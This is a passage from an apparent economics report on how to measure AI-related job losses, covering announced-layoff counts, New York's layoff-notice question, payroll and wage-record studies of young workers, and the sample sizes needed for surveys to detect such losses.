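The poll's estimate is probably too high, because a few mistaken answers can greatly inflate an estimate of something rare. About 38 of the 1,250 respondents said yes. If 25 of them misread the question or wrongly blamed AI, the true figure would be about 1 percent. Some may also have been freelancers who lost clients, a kind of loss the official supplement might not count. But the poll excluded everyone who had lost a job and not found another, and these may be the people AI hurt most. Dixon acknowledges this, and notes that workers can't easily know whether AI was responsible.

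### Five thousand a month

The most widely quoted figures come from public announcements. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, adds up the job cuts that employers announce and records the reasons they give. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023 and had counted 214,218 cuts attributed to AI by the end of November 2026, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The investment bank Goldman Sachs gives a similar figure of 208,000 for May 2023 through October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

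The 208,000 cuts over those 42 months average about 5,000 a month. That is 0.3 percent of the 1,666,000 layoffs and discharges in the BLS job-turnover survey for July 2026, a figure that WARN Firehose's *US Layoffs* (2026) reproduces.

The recent pace is faster. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026, or about 12,900 a month. Whether that is a lot depends on the comparison:

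| AI-attributed cuts in 2026 as a share of | Share |
|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 21% |
| Displaced workers, at the 2023–25 rate of about 206,000 a month | 6% |
| All layoffs and discharges, at the July 2026 rate | 0.8% |

The 21 percent covers only cuts that companies chose to announce, which are a small part of all layoffs. Companies announced 75,321 cuts for all reasons in November (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). The 0.8 percent is a share of a total that includes people dismissed for poor work and seasonal staff whose jobs were always going to end. Displaced workers are the fairest comparison, although the supplement relies on people remembering job losses from up to three years earlier.

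AI's share of announced cuts rose partly because other cuts fell. AI-attributed cuts rose 160 percent from the same months of 2025, while Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports a 41 percent fall in total cuts. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12 percent.

Monthly figures vary widely because a few large companies can dominate them. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026) shows 142 cuts attributed to AI in December 2025 and 3,462 in August 2026. The November figure was 20,992, more than 16 times October's. Andy Challenger, an executive at the company, pointed out that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, as well as technology companies.

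Announced job cuts are plans, and some take years to carry out. According to CFi.CN, the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble intends to use automation to reduce its supply-chain workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. If part of that reduction comes from workers retiring or quitting, the announced figure will overstate layoffs.

### The box that nobody ticked

In New York, employers with at least 50 staff must notify the state before a large layoff. Since March 2025, the state has used the notice form to ask whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that answers yes must name the technology. After about a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices, and the National Law Review reports that none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation.

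Chance is an unlikely explanation. If automation had contributed to layoffs at just 2 percent of those companies, and every affected company had admitted it, the probability that none of the 160 ticked the box would be only 4 percent. Yet companies elsewhere were publicly attributing thousands of cuts to AI in the same period.

One reason for the difference may be the audience. A company announcing cuts to investors may prefer to cite AI, which makes it look modern and efficient, rather than falling sales or earlier overhiring, which would make its managers look bad. A notice to the state offers no such benefit. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, a summary of reporting by WIRED, notes that companies risk harming their reputations if they admit to replacing people with AI. Employers may also worry about lawsuits or new taxes, and if they leave the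 box empty, they don't have to name a product.

Some employers may have answered honestly. A company that reorganized after buying AI software might not think the software "contributed" to the layoff, especially if its goal was to cut costs. We can't tell from the answers which explanation is right, so New York's zero is weak evidence that AI wasn't involved.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would legally require employers to disclose AI or automation as a factor in workforce reductions. A penalty might discourage false answers, but it would not help a manager who doesn't know whether AI was a factor. It might also lead cautious lawyers to list AI as a factor in every layoff at a company that uses it.

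### When the answers are most useful

Asking why jobs were lost is more useful early in a technology's spread. If a wholesaler installs an invoice system in March and lets two clerks go in April, the manager knows the two events are connected, even though payroll records don't show it. Five years later, the company may have moved offices, changed suppliers and redesigned most of its jobs around the system, which makes it harder to tell why a job was lost. Goldschlag argues that self-assessments are useful during this transition but become less so as firms make other investments alongside AI.

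More specific questions could make the answers easier to check. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) relays advice from Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast that a layoff plan citing AI must name the work that AI changes. A claim that software now matches 80 percent of invoices can be verified, unlike a claim that a company is "becoming AI-first". Asking separately about hiring could also identify some of the jobs that employers leave unfilled.

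Even inaccurate answers can reveal a trend if the error rate stays the same. Suppose managers recognize a quarter of the jobs lost to AI. If the true number doubles from 20,000 to 40,000 a month, the reported number also doubles, from 5,000 to 10,000. But the reported number would also double if losses stayed at 20,000 and managers began to blame AI for half of them instead of a quarter. Constant news about AI could easily cause such a shift, and statisticians could not tell from the answers alone whether job losses or managers' perceptions had changed.

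## What payroll and administrative records show

Payroll records show whom an employer paid and how much, regardless of what managers or workers believe caused a job loss. Researchers look for patterns in who joins and leaves the payroll. They could not do this for the whole country until after computers had spread through most American offices. With AI, they have been able to do it from the start, though the records have large gaps.

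### How wage reports become counts of hires

Every quarter, employers send their state's unemployment insurance agency a list of the people they paid, with each worker's Social Security number and total pay. The state uses the lists to decide who qualifies for benefits. It also sends copies to the Census Bureau, which replaces the Social Security numbers with codes. The Bureau uses other records to add each worker's age and sex and each employer's industry and location. A worker keeps the same code when she changes jobs, so the Bureau can follow her from one employer to the next.

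If the invoice clerk moved from the wholesaler to an insurer, her file might look like this:

| Quarter | Pay from the wholesaler | Pay from the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Second | $11,000 | None |
| Third | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| Fourth | None | $12,000 |

When a worker leaves a wholesaler for an insurer in the third quarter, the Census Bureau counts a hire at the insurer, which paid her that quarter but not the one before, and a separation at the wholesaler, which paid her that quarter but not the next. The Bureau combines millions of such records to produce the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which give hires, separations, employment and pay by industry, place and age.

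The Census Bureau started building these files in the late 1990s and published the first indicators in 2003. States joined one at a time, and only a few supplied records from the early 1990s. Until then, economists mostly had to rely on total employment, which combines two flows:

employment at the end = employment at the start + hires − separations

An insurer with 1,000 clerks might normally lose 300 a year and hire 300 to replace them. If it buys computers and hires only 200, it shrinks by 10 percent without laying anyone off. It would also end the year with 900 clerks if it hired 300 and laid off 100, but the people harmed would then be clerks who had jobs rather than applicants.

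The economists Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and Scott Schuh used Census records of factories to measure the job gains and losses that cancel out in employment totals. In an average year between 1973 and 1988, growing factories added jobs equal to about 9 percent of manufacturing employment, while shrinking ones cut about 10 percent, for a net loss of about 1 percent. Hires and separations were larger still, because factories also replaced people who quit. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) stopped its monthly survey of manufacturers' hires and separations in 1981 and did not begin its current survey of job turnover until December 2000, so the government had no regular national count of hires for most of the years when computers were entering offices.

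Most states' wage records don't include a worker's occupation or hours, and no state's include her tasks. If her quarterly pay falls, researchers usually can't tell whether she earned less per hour or worked fewer hours. The indicators based on these records also appear about three quarters after the period they describe, partly because the Bureau can't confirm that a worker has left a job until her name is missing from the next quarter's reports.

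### Comparing two changes

Researchers who study AI with these records mostly use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much employment changed in a group that AI could affect, then subtract the change in a group that it should affect less. Here is a hypothetical town with 2,000 young workers:

| Young workers in | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 1,000 | 950 | −5% |
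| Other occupations | 1,000 | 1,050 | +5% |

difference-in-differences = −5 − (+5) = −10 percentage points

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or a fall in the number of young people. The result measures AI's effect only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers check this by looking at earlier years. If exposed occupations had already been falling behind by 2 points a year, 8 of the 10 points would probably have happened anyway.

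The comparison can also exaggerate the effect when people move between the groups. In the town, 50 young people may have taken other jobs instead of exposed ones. Exposed occupations would then have lost 5 percent of their young workers and other occupations would have gained 5 percent, producing a 10-point gap with no change in total employment.

### The ADP payroll study

ADP runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Its records arrive within weeks and include job titles, which most state wage reports lack. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure and follows employment in each.

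Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Had the exposed occupations kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start. They had 89, a shortfall of 19 percent:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6 percent across the sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the records show no sign of mass displacement.

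An earlier version of the study, using data through September 2025, put the relative decline at 16 percent. That figure is not directly comparable with the current 19 percent because the method changed. The earlier estimate came from a regression that compared occupations within the same firm in the same month. A comparison across firms would wrongly attribute job losses to AI if, for example, young programmers tended to work for start-ups and start-ups cut staff of every kind when interest rates rose. By the simpler measure that the study now emphasizes, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026.

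The within-firm estimates still point in the same direction, but they have become more sensitive to how Brynjolfsson and colleagues prepare the data. About 30 percent of the sample has no job title, and the latest version fills in many of the missing titles from the same worker's other months. That change barely affected the simple comparison.

The 19 percent also overstates how many young people are missing from these payrolls. The total number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell only 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline. Some people who would once have become programmers or customer service representatives may have taken other work at the same firms. Young workers still did worse than older ones, whose employment grew in every age group.

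The decline came from reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people in highly exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, and that this likelihood fell at least as much as it did for young people in the least exposed jobs. Layoffs would have raised it. Questions about layoffs, such as those on New York's notice form, would therefore miss most of the decline.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from records of how people use Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The records distinguish conversations in which people delegate a task from those in which they get help with it. Employment of young workers was about 10 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's tendency to delegate tasks. Employment showed no such link with getting help, and the link with delegation was weaker among older workers. A general slump in office hiring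 would not obviously produce this pattern, although occupations where people delegate tasks to AI may differ in other ways.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

The Economist reports that two economists at Google, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI had fallen as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones, and that the fall began before ChatGPT came out. Morgan Frank and his colleagues also found that conditions for workers in exposed jobs had started to worsen before then.

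The ADP records also show an earlier shift. Exposed occupations did well during the pandemic because people could do many of them from home. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Their relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom. By November 2022 the exposed occupations were back to roughly their earlier position, and the decline should have stopped there if nothing else had been happening. Instead it continued for more than three years, by another 17 points. This is a good answer to the idea that firms were only correcting pandemic overhiring, but a weaker one to the idea of a slow decline with some other cause, because the records start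 in 2018 and two years of normal conditions are too few to establish a trend.

Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates leaves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths at about 18 points. But the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on software companies and banks. Dropping technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference.

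The finding about senior postings can be reconciled with the payroll data, because the same cut in hiring shrinks a group faster when more of its workers leave each year. Imagine a firm with 100 young workers and 100 experienced ones. Each year 30 of the young workers leave or turn 26, while 10 of the experienced workers leave, and the firm normally replaces them all. If it halves hiring in both groups, it ends the year with 85 young workers and 95 experienced ones, so young employment falls three times as much. A general hiring slowdown could therefore produce the same pattern in payroll data as a technology that replaces beginners.

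The hiring slowdown could also hit exposed occupations harder, because more of them require a degree and so more of their workers start at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this, but they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where normal hiring rates differ less between exposed and other occupations. They conclude that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed occupations by more than the slowdown explains.

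### Remote work as a rival cause

Remote work may also discourage employers from hiring beginners, and its effect is hard to separate from AI's because AI can help with most jobs that people can do from home.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) compares AI exposure and suitability for remote work as predictors of junior hiring, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both were included in one regression, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

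AI exposure and remote work usually occur together, so a regression has to rely on the exceptions to separate their effects. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists are exposed to AI but mostly can't work from home. Therapists and many lawyers can work remotely but are less exposed. If remote work is the cause, employment should be weakening among young therapists but not among young file clerks.

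In the ADP records, exposed occupations did worse in both kinds of job. Adjusting for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's measure reduced the estimated gap only from 18 to 15 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suggest that the studies disagree because Lambert and Schindler use job postings and online professional profiles instead of payrolls, and because they identify junior workers by the seniority of the role, while the ADP study uses age.

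Allowing for remote work removes about 15 percent of the estimate in the ADP records, but far more in the job postings and online profiles. These results are too far apart to dismiss either AI or remote work as an explanation. There is also some evidence that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt AI later. If so, adjusting for remote work could remove part of AI's own effect.

Adjusting for education weakens the ADP result more than adjusting for remote work does. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 to 9 points, and leaves it only marginally significant. Which figure is better depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work, the smaller one is better. But AI is good at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, so a high share of graduates may be another sign of exposure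 to AI. In that case, the adjustment removes part of what the study is trying to measure.

### Does the pattern hold outside ADP?

The ADP sample has few firms with fewer than ten employees and more exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared it with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's largest household survey. The table shows employment growth from 2022 to 2024 among the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, minus growth among those in the least exposed fifth.

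| | ADP records | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources give similar results for white-collar industries but not for schools, hospitals and government offices. Overall, the survey's gap is too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the difference comes from a revision to the survey's weights after the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration. Without weights, the gap is about 5 points, still well below 13. Firms that don't use ADP may also have hired some of the young people whom ADP's clients did not.

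Later household data fall in between. Using the Current Population Survey (CPS), Dominski and Lee found that between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent in the quarter of occupations whose exposure grew most and rose by 3 percent in the quarter whose exposure grew least. Their age group is wider, which should make the gap smaller than in the ADP data.

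Government wage records provide a more independent test because they cover nearly every private employer. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Census Bureau economist Lee Tucker used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which draw on these records. The data don't list occupations, so Tucker compared industries within states. This method counts janitors as exposed to AI if they work in an exposed industry, and counts a hospital's billing clerks as unexposed. After statistical adjustment, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, while it held steady in less exposed industries.

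Here too, the main cause was a fall in hiring, which began immediately. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but that did not restore the lost jobs. For example, if an industry shrinks from 100 young workers to 88 and its hires fall from 50 to 44, its hiring rate is 50 percent in both years.

Tucker estimates that up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment may have come from interest rates, and some estimates also show shifts around the start of the pandemic. The immediate drop in hiring is a little puzzling as an effect of AI, because few firms had reorganized around chatbots within months of their release. Any early effect probably came from employers holding back on hiring in expectation of what AI would do.

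### Following graduates by their major

Comparisons between occupations can put people who never find a job in their field in the wrong group. A computer science graduate who waits tables counts as a waiter, which makes the exposed group smaller and the comparison group larger. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) avoids this by classifying people by what they studied.

The researchers first used the American Community Survey to find which occupations recent graduates of each major had entered before the spread of AI, and averaged the exposure scores of those occupations. A major whose graduates mostly became accountants scores high, while nursing scores low. The outcomes come from a Census Bureau program that matches university transcripts to the linked wage records. *Employment Dynamic for Workers with Different College Degrees* (Dhamala, Kinsler and Pavan) describes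 these data. The researchers then sorted majors into ten groups by exposure, kept those groups fixed, and compared successive graduating classes, with 2022 as the benchmark (Hill 2026, *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*).

Graduates from the tenth of majors most exposed to AI became 5 percentage points less likely to have any job in the quarter after graduation, and their initial earnings fell by 13 percent. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the study's comparison of this fall in earnings with the losses of people who graduate into a large recession. About half of the fall came from lower pay within the sectors that employ these graduates, and the rest from a shift toward lower-paying sectors such as restaurants and retail.

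A hypothetical class of 100 graduates shows how such a split works:

| | In professional services | In retail | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier class | 80 at $70,000 | 20 at $35,000 | $63,000 |
| If only pay changes | 80 at $66,000 | 20 at $35,000 | $59,800 |
| Later class | 70 at $66,000 | 30 at $35,000 | $56,700 |

Average pay falls by 10 percent, roughly half because professional firms pay less and half because ten more people work in shops. A study of professional services workers alone would record a fall of 6 percent.

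The losses shrink as graduates gain experience, though graduates from the most exposed majors had not fully recovered by the end of the data. Hill points out that this group's earnings had already weakened before ChatGPT, when technology companies were cutting back, and that the study can't separate the effect of those cutbacks from that of AI. The figures also measure change, so a major with large losses can still pay well. McClure (2026), in *Graduation Disruption*, matched the majors with Federal Reserve data and found that computer-related majors still earned more than most others in 2024.

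The 5-point fall in employment doesn't mean that unemployment rose by 5 points, because people without a wage record may be freelancing or studying for another degree rather than looking for work. This is one reason the result is compatible with Fairlie and Wu's finding that unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly relative to other groups. Another is that they studied all recent graduates, while the large losses in the Census study are concentrated in one-tenth of majors. Fairlie and Wu also looked for patterns across occupations in 2026 and found some evidence that unemployment was linked to the availability of remote work.

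### Danish workers who use AI

None of these American studies has data on whether a particular worker or employer uses AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard collected such data in Denmark through two surveys, in late 2023 and 2024, which covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. They linked the answers to government registers that record each person's employer, earnings and hours.

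The researchers can compare the earnings of people who adopted chatbots with those of people who did not, and see whether they diverged after the technology arrived. Because the registers go back to before ChatGPT, the researchers can also check whether the two groups' earnings were already diverging before it arrived. Researchers could not make that check for computer users with the computer supplements to the CPS.

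The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), reports that most employers in these occupations had adopted chatbot initiatives and that workers said they were more productive. Yet the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, for workers or for workplaces. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. They also found no effects among heavy users or in early-career jobs. In RFBerlin's summary of the research, which has the same title, they liken the result to Solow's remark about computers.

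### Do the results conflict?

| Study | Who is compared | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | Employment 19% below its expected level |
| *You’re (not) Hired* | Workers aged 22–24 in more and less exposed industries | Mid-2025 | Employment down 12% |
| Orr and colleagues | New graduates of more and less exposed majors | About 2024 | Employment down 5 points, earnings down 13% |
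| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces that did and did not adopt chatbots | Late 2024 | No effect larger than 2% on earnings or hours |

The Danish and American studies mostly measured different things. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people and workplaces that took up AI with those that did not, while the American studies measured changes across whole occupations, industries or majors. A Danish survey of workers can't include people whom no employer hired, and such people account for most of the American decline.

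A comparison between adopters and non-adopters also misses any effect that they share. For example, if one insurer uses AI and another doesn't, but both expect software to handle routine claims soon, each might cut its trainee positions from 20 to 15. The industry would lose ten trainee positions because of AI, but the difference between the two firms would be zero. The American comparison would include that loss, along with the effects of anything else happening in insurance.

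Even a large effect on young workers can be undetectable in a workplace average. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8 percent of a workplace's staff and their number falls by 19 percent, total employment falls by 1.5 percent, which the Danish estimates can't rule out. This can't fully explain the difference between the Danish and American results, since Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect in early-career jobs. Danish employers may have responded differently, or part of the American decline may have causes other than AI.

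Lambert and Schindler's findings on remote work conflict with those of the ADP researchers, although both teams asked nearly the same question and used similar methods. Neither team had good data on which employers used AI. ADP removes firms' identities from its records, so researchers can't add that information. Most state wage reports omit workers' occupations, so researchers can't use them to link firms' answers about AI to occupations. Some economists therefore want employers to report occupation as well.

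Timing may matter as much as method, because the Danish estimates stop about two years after ChatGPT's launch. In the ADP records, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew from an average of about 13 points in 2024 to about 20 by mid-2026, so a third Danish survey could find an effect that the first two were too early to detect.

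## Which designs could detect AI job losses early

Better data on AI and jobs could come from new survey questions, from linking records that agencies already hold, or from AI companies. A good design has a short delay between a job loss and the first published figure that includes it. It also has a small minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true change that a survey of a given size would usually distinguish from chance. Finally, it offers some way to tell whether AI caused the change, gives comparable results from year to year, and is trusted enough that people accept unwelcome findings.

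### How large a rise can a survey detect?

Suppose a statistician interviews a random sample of some group of workers in May and a separate sample of the same size in June. The group's unemployment rate in May is 4 percent. Even if nothing changes, chance will make the two results differ. The standard error of the difference is

standard error = √(2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ respondents per month)

To limit false alarms to 5 percent, she ignores differences smaller than 1.96 standard errors. She also wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. The true rise must then be another 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff:

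smallest detectable rise = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

| Respondents per month | Standard error | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.39 points | 1.1 points |
| 300 | 1.6 points | 4.5 points |

The formula uses the 4 percent rate for both months, but sampling error grows as unemployment rises. Accounting for this barely changes the figure for the large sample but raises it to nearly 6 points for the small one.

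The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) that each respondent now represents about 3,500 people. This is more than the survey's nominal sample of 110,000 people would imply, because many households no longer answer. At that rate, 5,000 respondents represent 17.5 million people, about as many as work in office and administrative support. Nearly 200,000 of them could become unemployed before this comparison would usually detect the increase. An occupation with a million workers would have only about 300 respondents, and its unemployment rate would have to more than double for the comparison to usually detect the change.

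The Current Population Survey (CPS) differs from this simple example in two ways. To save on travel, the Census Bureau samples addresses in clusters, and neighbors often depend on the same employers. A tenth respondent from one town therefore adds less information than a first respondent from another. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance, the square of the standard error, by a design effect:

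design effect = 1 + (group members per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

With 11 members per cluster and a correlation of 0.05 within clusters, the design effect is 1.5. This raises the smallest detectable rise for the large group by a factor of √1.5, from 1.1 to 1.3 points. Clustering matters less for a rare occupation because few of its members live near each other.

Overlap between the samples works the other way. About three-quarters of the CPS sample carries over to the next month. If May's sample happens to include too many unemployed people, June's probably will too, and much of the error cancels out:

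variance of the change = variance with separate samples × (1 − overlap × correlation)

If people's answers in the two months have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by 37.5 percent. Before allowing for clustering, the smallest detectable rise is then 0.9 points instead of 1.1. The benefit is smaller over longer periods because only half the addresses are in the sample again a year later.

Statisticians can also pool several months. Comparing one quarter with the same quarter a year earlier would lower the figure from 1.1 to 0.6 points if each month had a fresh sample. But overlap is a drawback here, because interviewing the same people again adds less information than interviewing new ones. With an average correlation of 0.3 between the monthly estimates, the figure is 0.8 points for the large group and 3.3 for the small one. Pooling also hides recent changes. If unemployment jumps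 by 1.2 points in June, the average for April to June rises by only 0.4.

These limits have worsened. Twenty years ago, a monthly change of 0.18 point in the national unemployment rate was statistically significant, but it now takes two months of data for a change of that size to be significant. Even twenty years ago, a true change of exactly 0.18 point would have passed the test only about half the time, well short of 80 percent power.

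### Changing a question without losing the trend

A fixed core question would ask about AI in the same words in every round, but the meaning of those words can change. Goldschlag notes that people's understanding of AI shifts as the technology develops, so agencies will sometimes need to update their questions.

Statistical agencies can change a question's wording without a series break by using split samples. The agency sends the old wording to a random half of the sample and the new wording to the other half. Because the split is random, any difference beyond sampling error comes from the wording. If 24,000 firms answer one round of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), and about a quarter of them use AI, this test would usually detect a wording effect of 1.6 percentage points or more. Six rounds, enough to reach every panel, would lower that threshold to about 0.6 points.

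One test may not be enough to adjust the whole series. Suppose 24 percent of firms say yes to the old question and 30 percent to the new one. A statistician could add 6 points to the earlier figures or multiply them by 1.25. If the old rate was once 8 percent, the first method raises it to 14 percent and the second to 10. Keeping a tenth of the sample on the old wording for a few years would show which method fits better. The agency would also need separate adjustments for industries where the wording affects answers more.

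BLS used a larger version of this approach before it redesigned the CPS in 1994, running the new survey alongside the old one for 18 months with 12,000 households. This helped reassure users that later changes in the figures came from the economy, not the new method.

Asking employers the same question about AI use over time measures adoption but can't detect job losses on its own. Other designs require this adoption data to compare employers that use AI with those that don't.

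### Monthly questions for the same people

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) proposes asking three more questions in every monthly CPS: whether people used generative AI for work in the past month, how often they used it, and whether their employer provides it. The CPS already records employment, hours and pay, and interviews the same households more than once, so researchers could see what later happened to people who used AI.

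Suppose a study follows 60,000 workers for a year, 40 percent of whom use AI at the start. If about 4 percent of the workers are unemployed a year later, the study could usually detect a difference of roughly half a percentage point between users and non-users. Recruiting that many workers would take about a year, so the results would arrive after about two years, though monthly totals could be published within weeks.

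Even a clear difference would be weak evidence of cause. The workers AI displaces may never have used it, and those who do use it may differ from their colleagues in other ways, as computer users did. The CPS also follows addresses rather than people, so a clerk who loses her job and moves in with her parents drops out of the data. Asking people who have just lost a job whether their last employer used AI for similar work would fill part of the gap, though they may not know.

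The Foundation also drafted a longer annual supplement that asks users how much extra time they would need without AI, what tasks AI has taken over, and whether it has changed the size of their immediate team. Workers may notice that a colleague's post has stayed vacant even when no layoff occurs. But several teammates could report the same vacancy, so the answers would not give a count of lost jobs.

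### AI questions in the job-turnover survey

The monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) asks employers how many people they hired and how many quit or were laid off. In a letter published by Senator Young's office (2026), nine senators asked BLS to add these workers' occupations and wages to the survey. They also wanted to know how many hires, job postings and layoffs are directly related to the employer's use of AI.

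Goldschlag supports a question about whether the employer uses AI, and possibly a count of the hires and departures AI causes, but would get occupations from administrative records. The Foundation for American Innovation would give JOLTS a lower priority. Only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month, and having to look up the occupation and wage of every worker who joins or leaves could lead more of them to stop responding.

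The small sample is a problem even for a simple question about AI layoffs. If 1 percent of 7,500 businesses, or 75, report such layoffs in a typical month, the share would have to reach about 1.5 percent before a comparison of two separate months would usually detect the rise. The number of jobs involved would be even noisier, since one large employer could account for most of them.

Asking only whether the business uses AI is the better option. BLS could then compare hiring and layoffs at businesses that do and don't use AI, without relying on managers to explain them. The results could appear within a couple of months. BLS would still need to adjust for differences in size and industry, and a sample of this size would be large enough to compare only broad groups.

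### Linking firms' answers to their payrolls

The Census Bureau already has firms' answers about AI and wage records showing whom they hired. Linking them would show whether employment changed after a firm adopted AI. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, recommended this approach at a Senate hearing in July, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Goldschlag proposes tables of hires and separations at AI-using firms, broken down by industry and place.

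Firms grow and shrink for many reasons, which makes it harder to detect an effect. Suppose yearly employment growth has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across firms. With 5,000 firms that adopt AI and 15,000 that don't:

standard error = 30 × √(1/5,000 + 1/15,000) = 0.49 points

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × 0.49 = 1.4 points

This design could detect a modest effect across the economy, but not in a small industry. Researchers could look separately at workers under 25, for whom the effects may be larger.

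The wage records also cover the years before a firm adopted AI, so researchers could check whether adopters were already growing more slowly. BTOS surveys each firm for only a year, but the wage records continue after that. Researchers can already request access to confidential data at secure centers. The AEA Committee on Economic Statistics notes that they can match business surveys to other records there. But a regular official table would be more useful as an early warning than occasional research papers.

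Even with linked data, it can be hard to tell whether AI caused a change in employment. Firms may adopt AI because they are already reorganizing, and those that answer surveys may differ from those that don't. Comparing firms also misses any effects they share, which is a limit of the Danish study too.

Wage records take about nine months to become published indicators. Goldschlag suggests combining the Bureau's existing files with the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database that states update at least twice a month. Employers must report each hire within 20 days, so the combined data could show a fall in hiring within a month or two. Much of the decline among young workers in exposed jobs has been in hiring, so this may be the fastest useful signal that existing records could provide.

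### Occupation codes on wage records

Most states' wage records don't list workers' occupations, so researchers can't tell from them whether an insurer lost claims clerks or cleaners. Washington State now requires employers to report an occupation code for each worker. If every state did the same, researchers could count nearly all employees in an occupation and see which employers had hired or lost them.

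A near-complete count has no sampling error. If an occupation of a million people shrank by 1 percent, the records would show 10,000 fewer jobs, a loss too small to detect among 300 CPS respondents. But employers might code similar jobs differently, or recode hundreds of workers when they change payroll software. An agency could mistake the recoding for a change in employment unless it checked how many workers had changed codes without changing jobs.

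The codes would show which occupations were shrinking, but not why. Researchers would still need exposure scores or data on which firms use AI.

Adding the codes nationwide would probably take years, because states control what their unemployment insurance systems collect. The Foundation for American Innovation lists three options for the federal government: require the codes by law, pay states to update their systems, or write a model law and technical standards for states to adopt. A House appropriations committee draft for fiscal year 2027 recommends common data standards.

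Tax returns are another possible source, because Americans write their occupation on the main income tax form. Researchers have already coded many of these answers, and the Census Bureau could match the codes to wage records without asking employers for anything. But people file only once a year, and someone who lost her job as a clerk in June might write "clerk," "unemployed" or her new occupation the following April. Returns would therefore work best for recording people's occupations before their workplace began using AI, and wage records could then show what happened afterwards.

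Neither source would give an occupation for graduates who never find their first job. Goldschlag recommends expanding the Census program that links university transcripts to wage records, so researchers can classify these graduates by what they studied.

### Matching AI companies' customers

Statistical agencies would have less need to ask firms about AI if they knew which ones bought it. Goldschlag proposes that AI companies give the agencies information about their business customers. The agencies would match these businesses to their own records, as the Census Bureau already does with firms that hold patents.

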